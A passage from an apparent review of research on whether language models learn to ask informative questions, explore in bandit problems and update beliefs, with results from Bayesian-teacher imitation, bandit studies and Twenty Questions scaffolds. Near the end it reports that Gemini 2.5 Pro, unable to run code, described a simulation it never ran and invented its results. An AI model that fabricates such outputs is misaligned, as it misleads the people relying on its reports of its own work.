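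Lampinen and colleagues reply to Pearl, who argued that a system trained only on observed data is confined to association whatever its objective. They point out that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental data when someone else reads them. They still expect models trained on their own actions to develop more robust strategies than models that only read about experiments.

### Predicting an ideal questioner

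These experiments left out the central step of an inquiry, choosing the next query based on the answers so far. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) tested this step with three games from the benchmark in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for problems where the solver must ask for information.

In the circuit game, three hidden circuits each turn three binary inputs into one binary output. The player knows how many AND, OR and NOT gates the circuits contain in total. Each query reveals one of the 24 outputs, and after 18 queries the player must state all 24. In the film game, a simulated user scores films on eight attributes with hidden weights. The player asks ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, then recommends one of 40 other films. In the word game, the player tries to find a hidden word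 among 40 five-letter words, and each guess gets colored feedback on its letters, as in Wordle.

For each game Li and colleagues wrote a Bayesian teacher, an ordinary program that contains no neural network. In the circuit game it works as follows:

1. It lists every set of 24 outputs that the gates could produce. One supply of gates allows 3,924 sets, all equally likely at the start, which is 11.9 bits of uncertainty.
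2. For each query it has not yet asked, it adds up the probabilities of the sets that would give the answer 1. It asks the query for which this total is closest to a half, because that query has the highest expected information gain.
3. It updates its belief on the answer, using a close approximation to Bayes' rule, and returns to step 2.
4. After 18 queries it states the most probable set.

With 3,924 possible sets and at most 1 bit of information from each answer, the best possible result is about 12 queries. The teacher identified the right set after 12.3 queries on average, compared with 17.8 for a version that chose its queries at random.

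The teacher then played between 3,000 and 4,000 training games of each kind, none of them from the benchmark. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the teacher's side of the records token by token. One version of the records contained only the queries and the final answer, while the other also included the teacher's belief before each move. In the circuit game, this belief was a list of 24 probabilities, one for each output. The training did not depend on whether the model won.

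| Game | Measure | Before training | Trained on actions only | Trained on actions and written beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Share of games with all three circuits solved | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Films | Rank of the recommended film (0 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.496 | 0.396 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Words | Average attempts, out of at most 40 | 31.97 | 19.16 | 3.37 | 2.29 |

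A rank of 0.100 means that the recommended film was on average about the user's fifth favorite of the 40. The small model also did better on the benchmark's own measures than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model Badola and colleagues tested in 2025. It recovered 97% of individual circuits, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the prompts differed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model.

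The improvement over the untrained model overstates how much the small model learned about inquiry, because some of the gain came from learning the format. Before training, the model phrased every film question in a way the game rejected, and about a third of its final circuit answers were malformed. A fairer comparison is with a model that learned the same format from a teacher that held the same kind of beliefs but chose its queries at random. Trained only on records of actions, that model solved 50% of the circuit games, while the model that had learned from informative queries solved 92%.

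The queries show the same difference. The model trained on informative circuit queries asked the most informative query available on 95% of its turns, and its teacher did so on 96%. The model trained on the random teacher's queries did so on 31% of its turns, and its teacher on 28%.

The model had trained on the game only by prediction, and the benchmark's circuits were new to it. The strong form of the argument from the objective, that no text can teach a predictor to choose informative queries, is therefore false for new problems of a familiar kind. The results fit the modest form very well, since each model's queries were about as informative as those of the inquirer it had learned to predict.

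### When copying the questions was not enough

Records of actions alone were enough for circuits because most of the solution appears in the answers to the queries. The player can copy 18 of the 24 outputs from those answers and deduce the other six from the supply of gates. In the film game, no answer reveals a weight, so the player must estimate eight weights from ten preferences and then score each of 40 films. A model that has learned to write only its moves must do all of this before it writes the first word of the title.

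Li and colleagues located the failure by testing the model's questions and its use of the answers separately. They first gave the actions-only model a record of its teacher's ten questions, with the user's answers, and asked it for a recommendation. It named the user's favorite film 8.5% of the time, no more often than with its own questions. They then applied an ideal calculation to the model's own questions and the user's answers, and this found the favorite 30.5% of the time. The model had asked fairly useful questions but could not work out what the answers implied. The model trained on written beliefs named the favorite 34.5% of the time. Before recommending, it wrote down its estimate of the weights and a score for every film, so it only had to pick the film with the highest score.

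The word game went wrong in a similar way. The actions-only model failed to find the word in 155 of 400 games. In 150 of those, its guesses had already ruled out every other word, but it kept repeating guesses or making invalid ones. Written beliefs did not help at first, when the records listed the remaining candidates as whole words and the model needed an average of 31.9 attempts on 100 test games. Llama processes text in chunks, such as EN and ACT for ENACT, which makes it hard to tell which letter is in which place. When the records spelled the words out letter by letter and checked each candidate against the feedback, the average fell to 3.1, although the loss was the same in both versions.

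Badola and colleagues found that both skills also mattered in commercial models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash complete each other's film games. The pair scored about 75% regardless of which model asked the questions and which made the recommendation. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 84% and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 67%.

### A larger language model as the teacher

A much larger language model was a poor teacher. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play the same training games, with software that blocked illegal moves. It made the most informative circuit query 30% of the time, hardly more often than the teacher that made random queries, and it solved 0.2% of the games. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on its records made equally poor queries and solved none.

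That model nevertheless predicted its teacher better than the other models predicted theirs. Its loss on circuit records was 0.016, compared with 0.061 for the model trained on the Bayesian teacher's actions. The large model's moves were poor but easy to predict, like those of the detectives who usually ask about the pianist.

A perfect teacher also has a drawback, because its records contain no examples of noticing and correcting a mistake. In about 2% of the word games, the model trained on written beliefs got stuck, usually because it had wrongly crossed the secret word off its list. It then typically repeated one guess until its attempts ran out. A model that trained on its own games would run into such situations and could learn from them.

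### A new kind of game

The most serious limit on the result is that the training did not transfer to a new game. Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on two of the games and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. All the games used the same format for moves, so formatting could not explain a failure. The models learned their two training games well, but on the third they were no more successful than the untrained model.

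Training on films and words made the model's queries in the circuit game worse. Before that training, its queries provided enough information to identify the circuits in 46% of games, although it never stated them correctly; afterwards, they did so in 5%. The average number of attempts in the word game went from 30.6 to 30.0, and the share of film games in which the model recommended the user's favorite went from 2.2% to 2.8%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance.

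A model might be able to identify informative queries but still fail at an unfamiliar game, so Li and colleagues tested this ability separately. They trained models to rank eight possible queries by expected information gain in two games, then tested their rankings in the third. The trained model had to beat both the untrained model and a control trained on scrambled rankings, and it failed to do so in all three combinations of games. In the circuit game, it tended to open with inputs made up mostly of ones, which gave less information than the best opening would have.

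These models had therefore learned three separate procedures rather than a general skill of asking informative questions. This is evidence against the claim that imitation teaches inquiry in general, but it doesn't prove that prediction can never do so. Two games are very few to generalize from, and the agent in the five-variable test also did poorly when its records lacked variety. Li and colleagues trained one small model, with a single run in most conditions, and they leave open whether a wider range of games would help.

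### Learning to update beliefs

Transfer has gone better for the belief-updating step alone. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated traveler with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveler wanted. It learns this whatever it recommends, so it cannot choose what to find out.

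Without special training, models learned little from the traveler's choices. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, recommended the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, compared with 33% for random guessing. An ideal Bayesian program improved from 58% to 81% over the same rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, such models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

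Qiu and colleagues then trained models to predict an assistant's recommendations, again with the next-token loss. When the assistant was an oracle that always named the right flight, Gemma reached 61% after five rounds. When it was the Bayesian program, whose early recommendations were often wrong, Gemma reached 76%. This is probably because the program's guesses depend only on what the model can also see. In the first round, nothing in the conversation points to the oracle's choice, so its records give the right answers without showing how far the evidence supports them.

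Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found that the traveler's probable preferences were easier to read from the internal activity of the Bayesian-taught Gemma than from that of the oracle-taught one. When the researchers transplanted the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian-taught model's. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

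Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over from flights to hotels and to a web shop with real products. This is consistent with the failure that Li and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. Choosing a hotel is much like choosing a flight, since someone with hidden preferences again picks from a few options with known features. The circuit game involves no person with preferences. The models also had to learn different things, since the flight models never chose a query. Either difference could explain why only the flight skill transferred.

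### Training on what an agent does not know

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, kept the next-token loss but changed the text the model predicts. Developers sometimes train agents to predict what they will observe after an action, which is called world modeling. Cai and colleagues object that the next observation may leave out what the agent needs to know to act. For example, opening a drawer reveals what is in it but not whether the agent has to clean a cup before putting it away.

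In agent-authored world modeling, the agent pauses at each point in a stored record and writes three things it believes about its surroundings and three open questions whose answers could change its next move. Software searches other records for relevant evidence. A second language model uses that evidence to correct the beliefs and answer the questions where it can, and the agent learns to predict the resulting text.

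A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to do simulated household chores by imitating a small set of successful demonstrations. With the demonstrations alone, it completed 12.0% of the chores. When it first learned to predict the next observation, it completed only 3.1%. When it first learned from the agent-authored text, it completed 24.7%, but leaving out the agent's own beliefs and questions lowered this to 18.0%. The advantage of the agent-authored text shrank but remained after reinforcement learning, when the three versions reached 74.0%, 76.8% and 83.1%.

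This supports the argument from the data, because the same loss gave very different results depending on the text. It is weaker evidence about inquiry. The agent identified gaps in its knowledge, but the software looked up the evidence and another model wrote the answers. The agent may have learned only useful facts about household chores, and the experiment did not test whether it became better at finding things out for itself. Human reviewers judged 70% of a small sample of the answers factually correct.

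### How far ordinary text resembles these records

Unlike most writing, each of the records used to teach informative querying showed a complete search by an excellent inquirer, and the most useful ones also stated what the inquirer believed at every step. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that scientific articles and accounts of debugging contain similar sequences of interventions, results and explanations. However, many of these articles and accounts leave out the search.

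Some evidence suggests that ordinary text had not taught small models of 2024 these skills. Before its training on the games, Li and colleagues' model produced the most informative circuit query on 24% of turns, no better than chance. The pretrained models that Qiu and colleagues tested on the flight task showed no meaningful improvement over the rounds. But Chinchilla's success with four worked examples suggests that pretraining had given it some relevant ability, at least for using the results of experiments. None of these studies varied the amount of recorded search in the pretraining text, so they cannot show how much a model would need or how untidy the records could be.

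## Bandit problems: what a model predicts and what it chooses

In a bandit problem, the player faces several options without knowing the average reward of each. On each turn the player chooses one option and sees its reward, but learns nothing about the others. The aim is to earn the largest total reward. In the circuit, film and word games, a query only used up a turn. Here every query also earns a reward, so the player never has to decide between asking and acting, but trying an option to learn about it can mean giving up a larger reward from another.

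The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine, and Ortega and colleagues' example of the five slot machines was a bandit problem. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the player can exploit an option that has paid well so far or explore options that may pay more. Researchers score the player by regret, the average payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time:

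R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over turns t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the option the player chose on turn t.

The greedy rule is to try every option once and then always choose the one with the highest average payoff so far. The greedy questioner described earlier chose queries for the information they would give, but a greedy bandit player gives information no value. Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.8 and option B pays 1 with probability 0.5. The chance that A fails on its first try and B pays is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A's average is then 0, and B's average can never fall to 0 because B has already paid once. The greedy player therefore never tries A again and gets no more evidence about it, however long the game lasts. The player loses 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 a turn on average, or about 30 over 100 turns.

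The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. A common version chooses the option with the highest score:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has tried that option. The bonus shrinks when the player tries the option and slowly grows when the player neglects it. After the unlucky start, A scores 1.18 and B scores 2.18, so the player chooses B. But A's score keeps rising, and the player returns to A by turn 7 at the latest, even if B pays every time.

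Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. The player keeps a belief about each option's payoff, draws one value at random from each belief, and chooses the option with the highest draw. The player therefore chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given those beliefs. If the player began by treating every payoff rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that A is better after the unlucky start is 1/6, which is also the probability that the player tries A on the next turn. Under both UCB and Thompson sampling, the average regret per turn falls toward zero as the game goes on.

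### Greedy language models

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played bandit games without special training. In the main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others each did so 40% of the time. With the plainest prompt, in more than 60% of its 500-turn games, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never pressed it again.

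The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's tries and average payoff, and an instruction to reason before choosing. Most of the others either abandoned the best button or kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

The software did part of the model's work by summarizing the results. When GPT-4 had to read the raw list instead, it never chose the best button in the second half of 12% of 200-turn games, compared with 3% with the summary. But bookkeeping was only part of the problem. With the summary but neither the hint nor the reasoning, GPT-4 followed the greedy rule almost exactly, choosing the button with the highest average on 99% of turns, and it stopped choosing the best button in six games out of ten.

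*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this behavior in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In games of 50 turns with ten buttons, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns. Without written reasoning, all three models tried about a quarter of the buttons.

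The smallest model also copied. When the researchers gave it invented histories in which one button appeared again and again, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that copying is a side effect of training on prediction, which is plausible because text that repeats something often keeps repeating it. But the largest model was also first trained on next-token prediction, so that kind of training does not make copying inevitable.

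The largest model had a different weakness. The researchers asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the highest-scoring button correctly 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

Reinforcement learning helped but did not solve the problem. After training on the payoffs from its own games, the smallest model tried about half of the ten buttons, and a bonus for untried buttons raised this to 70%. The most effective change, which needed no training, was to have the software make the model try every button once at the start. With this change, the largest model came close to UCB's regret. It could use the results once it had them, so it had failed mainly at choosing which buttons to try.

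Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest model to predict the moves in 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, after which the model's regret was comparable to UCB's. This result agrees with those from imitating experimenters, although the test games were again of the kind the model had trained on.

### Where reasoning models stand

Reasoning models show much less of this failure in simple games. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that letting models think before choosing made their exploration more purposeful and lowered their regret. Some of these models played much like people when the payoffs stayed fixed, but even the models that reasoned explored mostly at random when the payoffs changed over time.

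In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that the names of the options could still mislead such models. In their simplest game, three options gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. They named the options either with random strings or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, they called the best option "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

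| Player | Random names | Accurate names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. Relying on the names is reasonable in itself, since an option called "Highest" is usually worth trying first. The mistake was leaving the other options untested when checking them would have taken two turns. Gemini mostly did check, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation game where the misleading names drew on general knowledge. A warning about misleading names usually reduced regret in games that had them and increased it in the others.

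Austin and colleagues also found that models switched options more readily after a negative payoff, even when every option paid a negative amount. They attribute both effects to associations learned from pretraining text. This explanation is reasonable, but all three models had also been post-trained, and the researchers ran each version of the game only ten times.

Total payoff cannot show whether a player chose badly or misread the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a four-button task to separate these errors. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 turns, often with some blocked, then had to name the 90% button and was scored only on that answer.

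The researchers then calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have found the button from the evidence each player had collected. The gap between the player and this ideal reasoner measured the loss from errors of inference. The further gap between the ideal reasoner and a perfect player who also chose every press measured the loss from errors of choice. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from choice by only 3.0.

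People found the special button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, while a perfect player would find it in 67.8%. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and the difference was significant for all but one. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button most likely to be special, so greediness doesn't explain the models' worse choices. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

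Adding randomness is a poor remedy. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that sampling settings that made the models' output more random changed the surface pattern of their choices but not their underlying strategy. A better remedy is to build exploration into the scaffold. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent, but the best ordinary agent using it was not significantly better than an agent that used the weaker GPT-4o with Thompson sampling built into its scaffold.

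Stronger models also explore more when nobody gives them a goal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes agents that could explore three environments for up to 100 steps without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints on average, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning does not always increase exploration. Training on tasks lowered the coverage of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 28.5% to 18.8%. In Schmied and colleagues' games, exploring early raised the total payoff, but a score that depends only on finishing a task may reward a model for going straight to the goal. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are about a year old, so current leading models may do better.

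### Predictions that move and decisions that do not

A bandit player knows what the options are, but the detective in the stolen-painting example might also need to decide whether the evidence justifies looking beyond the eight guests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of decision in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* They used a row of 16 positions, each labeled 0 or 1. Under a simple rule, the labels are 0 up to some position and 1 from there on. Under a richer rule, they later return to 0. Noise flips 8% of the labels.

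Suppose everything fits a simple rule whose ones begin at position 4, except that position 15 has twice come up 0. This could be noise, a quirk of position 15 or a sign of the richer rule. The model can carry on as before, record an exception for position 15, wait for the next label, or pay to include the richer rules in its future predictions. Paying is the best decision only if:

gain per prediction × predictions left > price + value of the best alternative

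In this example, the probability of a richer rule is 0.71. If the next label will be for position 16, the best action is to pay when the price is low, wait when it is higher, and record an exception when it is higher still. Strong evidence for the new hypothesis is therefore not enough to determine the best action.

The researchers tested thirteen versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. At the points where paying was the best decision, they separately asked each model to predict a label. Every model's predictions had moved toward the richer rule at 53% to 65% of these points. Yet ten of the thirteen never chose to pay, and the other three made decisions that did not follow their predictions. Listing the failed predictions in the prompt did not help. A check at 32 billion parameters found the same insensitivity to the history.

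The researchers then told the models how much they would gain per prediction by paying. All became more likely to pay as the gain rose, but eleven ignored both the price and the number of predictions left. Three models that could reason at length, including Qwen 3 8B, weighed all three quantities in roughly the right proportions. When the prompt did not state the gain, only Qwen finished reasoning within the limit, and it still failed to estimate the gain from the history.

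Part of the failure came before the decision, because the models changed their predictions in response to errors without representing the rule that explained those errors. A model that had found the richer rule but failed to act on it would change its predictions only at positions where the two rules disagree. The language models also changed theirs at much lower positions, as if the ones began at a different position.

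Small transformers trained from scratch on the task learned when to pay, and one version learned from the payoffs alone, without seeing any correct decisions. The transformer design was therefore not the obstacle. General post-training did not fix the problem in the language models, since Li, Chen and colleagues found much the same behavior at every stage, including after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

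### Training a model to act on its belief

Specific training can repair some of this gap. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, used everyday decisions with two possible mistakes. One case describes a student who has passed no courses so far. The model gives a probability p that the student will drop out and decides whether to intervene. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Intervening is the better choice when:

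p > 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The researchers tested six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The probability also shifted when the researchers added the costs, although the costs are not evidence about the student.

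Each training example combined the model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. The researchers then trained the model on these examples with the ordinary next-token loss. Contradictions became less common in every model, including in subject areas left out of the training. When the examples included a written calculation, three of the larger models got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong in familiar kinds of problem. Unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs were harder. When the training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, models trained to answer without a calculation still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases.

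Training transferred between subjects, whereas questioning skill learned in two games did not carry over to a third. The models had less to work out when moving between subjects because the same decision rule applied in every case and the training covered 15 subject areas.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect missing information. They replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. A correct answer gave a probability, identified what was missing and made no decision. The models identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases before training, when answering directly, and in 85% to 99.7% after training.

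A drawback of this training was that the models still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of cases with complete information. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases, which gave 88% to 99% correct answers for five of the six models. Inquiry requires recognizing gaps in the information, but these models only had to report a gap. They did not have to find the missing cost or judge whether finding it was worth the effort.

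### Exploration from prediction alone

In one setting, a predictor explores well without having seen a good explorer. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, generated many bandit problems with five options and recorded a history of fairly haphazard plays and payoffs for each problem. They then trained a transformer to predict the truly best option, which they knew because they had created the problems. The loss was the same as in next-token prediction, applied to the name of the best option.

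After training, the transformer starts a new problem with an empty history. The software draws an option from the transformer's predicted probabilities, adds the payoff to the history, and repeats. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that this amounts to Thompson sampling, which means assigning probabilities to the problems the model could be facing, drawing one problem according to those probabilities, and playing the best option for it.

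After option A has failed once and option B has succeeded once, the predictor with the lowest loss gives A a 1/6 probability of being the best option, because that is how often A would turn out to be best in such cases. If the predictor chooses by sampling from these probabilities, it tries A one time in six, as Thompson sampling does. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence under certain conditions, and in tests their transformer explored about as well as standard bandit rules. When the rewards followed a hidden pattern, the transformer learned to exploit it, even though the players in its training histories had ignored the pattern.

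The training also avoids the self-delusion in the example of the prize and the frog. The trainer knows the best option but uses that knowledge only in the answer the model has to predict. The plays in the history do not depend on that knowledge, so the model learns to treat past payoffs, but not past choices, as evidence.

How the software turns the prediction into a choice is equally important. Suppose it played greedily, always taking the most probable option instead of drawing one at random. After the unlucky start it would choose B. Even after hundreds of plays had shown that B pays half the time, the probability that A is better would be only 1/4, so the software would never try A again, although the model's predictions were perfect.

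This result shows that a model can learn to explore by being trained to predict, but the training target differed from that of ordinary pretraining. Each history came with the correct answer, regardless of what the people or programs in it had chosen. Ordinary text sometimes has this form, as when a report on several treatments ends by naming the one that worked best. More often, it records only what someone chose to do next.

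## Twenty Questions: choosing what to ask

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. Unlike a bandit player, who chooses among a few fixed options and must learn their payoffs from scratch, the questioner has to compose every question but already knows the relevant facts. A language model playing the answerer can usually tell whether an okapi has hooves, so when it loses as the questioner, it has probably asked poor questions or made poor use of the answers, for example by never thinking of an animal that fits them.

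Twenty questions is a generous limit. If each question halved the remaining candidates, twenty would single out one object among 2²⁰, or about a million. Researchers typically test models on about 100 objects of a given kind, although the models don't see the list.

Psychologists used the game long before anyone tried it on language models. *Re-Search* (2026) recounts that young children tend to test single guesses and move to questions that narrow the field as they grow older. In the case of the stolen painting, a younger child might ask about the pianist, while an older one might ask who slept upstairs. Choudhury and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models played such games badly. The models could write a sensible question in isolation but often failed to adapt the next one to earlier answers. Those models are now obsolete, but their failure led researchers to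 try two remedies: calculating the best question outside the model, and training the model to ask better ones.

### Calculating the question outside the model

BED-LLM, the method that Choudhury and colleagues built, leaves the model unchanged and puts the choice of question in the scaffold. On each turn, the scaffold does the following:

1. It prompts the model for a varied list of objects that might fit the answers so far, and adds them to the objects still standing from the previous turn.
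2. It checks each object against every earlier answer by having the model estimate how likely that answer would be if the object were the target. It discards any object that makes an earlier answer too unlikely and gives the rest equal probabilities.
3. It shows the model the remaining objects and prompts it for several questions that would split them roughly in half.
4. For each pair of a question and an object, it reads off the probability that the model gives to "yes". From these it calculates the expected information gain of each question.
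5. It asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer. If only one object remains, it asks whether that is the target.

Step 4 uses a second form of the formula for expected information gain. It gives the same result as the first but measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the object:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | object)

Suppose four animals remain, and the question is whether the animal can fly. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for two animals and 0.05 for the other two. The average is 0.5, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the animal would still leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so asking the question gains the difference, 0.71 bits. For the earlier question about thrash metal and death metal, these two uncertainties are almost equal, so the gain is close to zero.

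Earlier methods assumed that the object always determines the answer, which is equivalent to using only the first term, so they would have rated the thrash-metal question highly. When Choudhury and colleagues dropped the second term from BED-LLM, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing celebrities fell from 86% to 64%.

The tests covered six models from 2024, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things to guess. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model for its next question, and did not lower the rate in any test. The table shows how GPT-4o did under several setups.

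| How GPT-4o's question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model wrote out its thoughts first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picked from the scaffold's list of questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The scaffold calculated it from the model's unchecked beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| The scaffold calculated it from checked beliefs (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

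The fourth row shows why the scaffold does not rely on the model's own reading of the dialogue. The simplest way to get a belief is to give the model all the questions and answers and have it name objects that fit. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o regularly named objects that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon, and both problems grew worse as the dialogue went on. Even before the first question, models tended to favor a few objects heavily. A question that splits the wrong list of animals in half is of little use, and for animals and things, the calculation with unchecked beliefs did worse than no calculation.

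Choudhury and colleagues also had the model imagine each possible answer and then state its belief about the object. This lowered GPT-4o's success rate on animals from 93% to 70%. A model can more easily give a usable probability for "yes" or "no" than for each of the many animals it might name.

### What the outside calculation shows

In BED-LLM, the model supplies the objects, the questions and the probability of each answer. The scaffold adds only the checking, the arithmetic and the rule for choosing a question. GPT-4o's low score under direct prompting therefore didn't come from ignorance about animals or an inability to write a good question. The third row of the table shows that even with a good list of questions, the model often failed to pick the best one.

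This fits the modest form of the argument from the objective, since a model that predicts what a typical player would ask won't necessarily ask the best question it could write. Another possible explanation is that the model can't compare questions before it writes one. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses settings from BED-LLM under which the scaffold weighs 15 questions against 15 objects, which requires 225 separate probabilities. A model that writes its question immediately can't do this calculation first, however it was trained. If that is the main problem, a reasoning model should be able to do the calculation itself.

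Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* by rebuilding BED-LLM and comparing it with a single prompt on three open reasoning models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families. With the prompt, the model had to list up to ten animals that were still possible, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. If three or fewer animals fitted, it had to guess the most likely one. BED-LLM no longer had a consistent advantage, as the prompt matched it throughout the game and sometimes beat it.

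The scaffold's arithmetic had therefore compensated for a weakness of particular models. But the prompt still supplied the whole procedure, so the result does not show that these models would have found it unaided. Reasoning also does not help every model. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) switched on reasoning in Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, without giving it such a procedure, and it solved fewer games in each of the four categories they tried.

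### Whether models update like Bayesians

Filbry and colleagues also examined the belief-updating step separately. They first checked whether models' probabilities follow the basic rules of probability. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers often broke those rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those prices would pay 1.05 for a certain return of 1. Putting the related questions in one chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, made the probabilities mostly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro then contradicted itself in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30.

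Their next test used Twenty Questions with 40 target animals. At each turn, the model judged how well each candidate animal fitted the whole dialogue. The researchers compared these judgments with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. The comparison uses only the model's own judgments, so a gap means the model failed to combine them correctly. Without reasoning, all five models soon drifted far from Bayes' rule. Reasoning reduced the gap for each of the three models that supported it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent over about ten answers.

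To measure accuracy as well as consistency, they invented fictional proteins whose properties follow stated probability distributions. In one case, four proteins were initially equally likely, and a single measurement practically ruled out two of them. The measurement was about 29 times as likely for one of the remaining proteins as for the other, so the correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B identified the more likely protein but gave probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, a ratio of less than two to one. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got the exact answer.

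Such errors hurt performance. In both environments, models without reasoning ended with a probability for the true hypothesis more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player that also chose the experiments. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player on the simpler protein problems.

The harder protein problems have no exact formula and require a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it described a simulation it had not performed and made up the results. In one case, it gave a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 0.266.

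Next-token prediction therefore did not leave these models permanently unable to update beliefs. The models that succeeded had also gone through post-training for reasoning, so the experiments don't show how much of the skill came from pretraining. They show that the distrust of models' beliefs that motivated BED-LLM was justified for GPT-4o but is less so for reasoning models with tools.

### Training the model to ask

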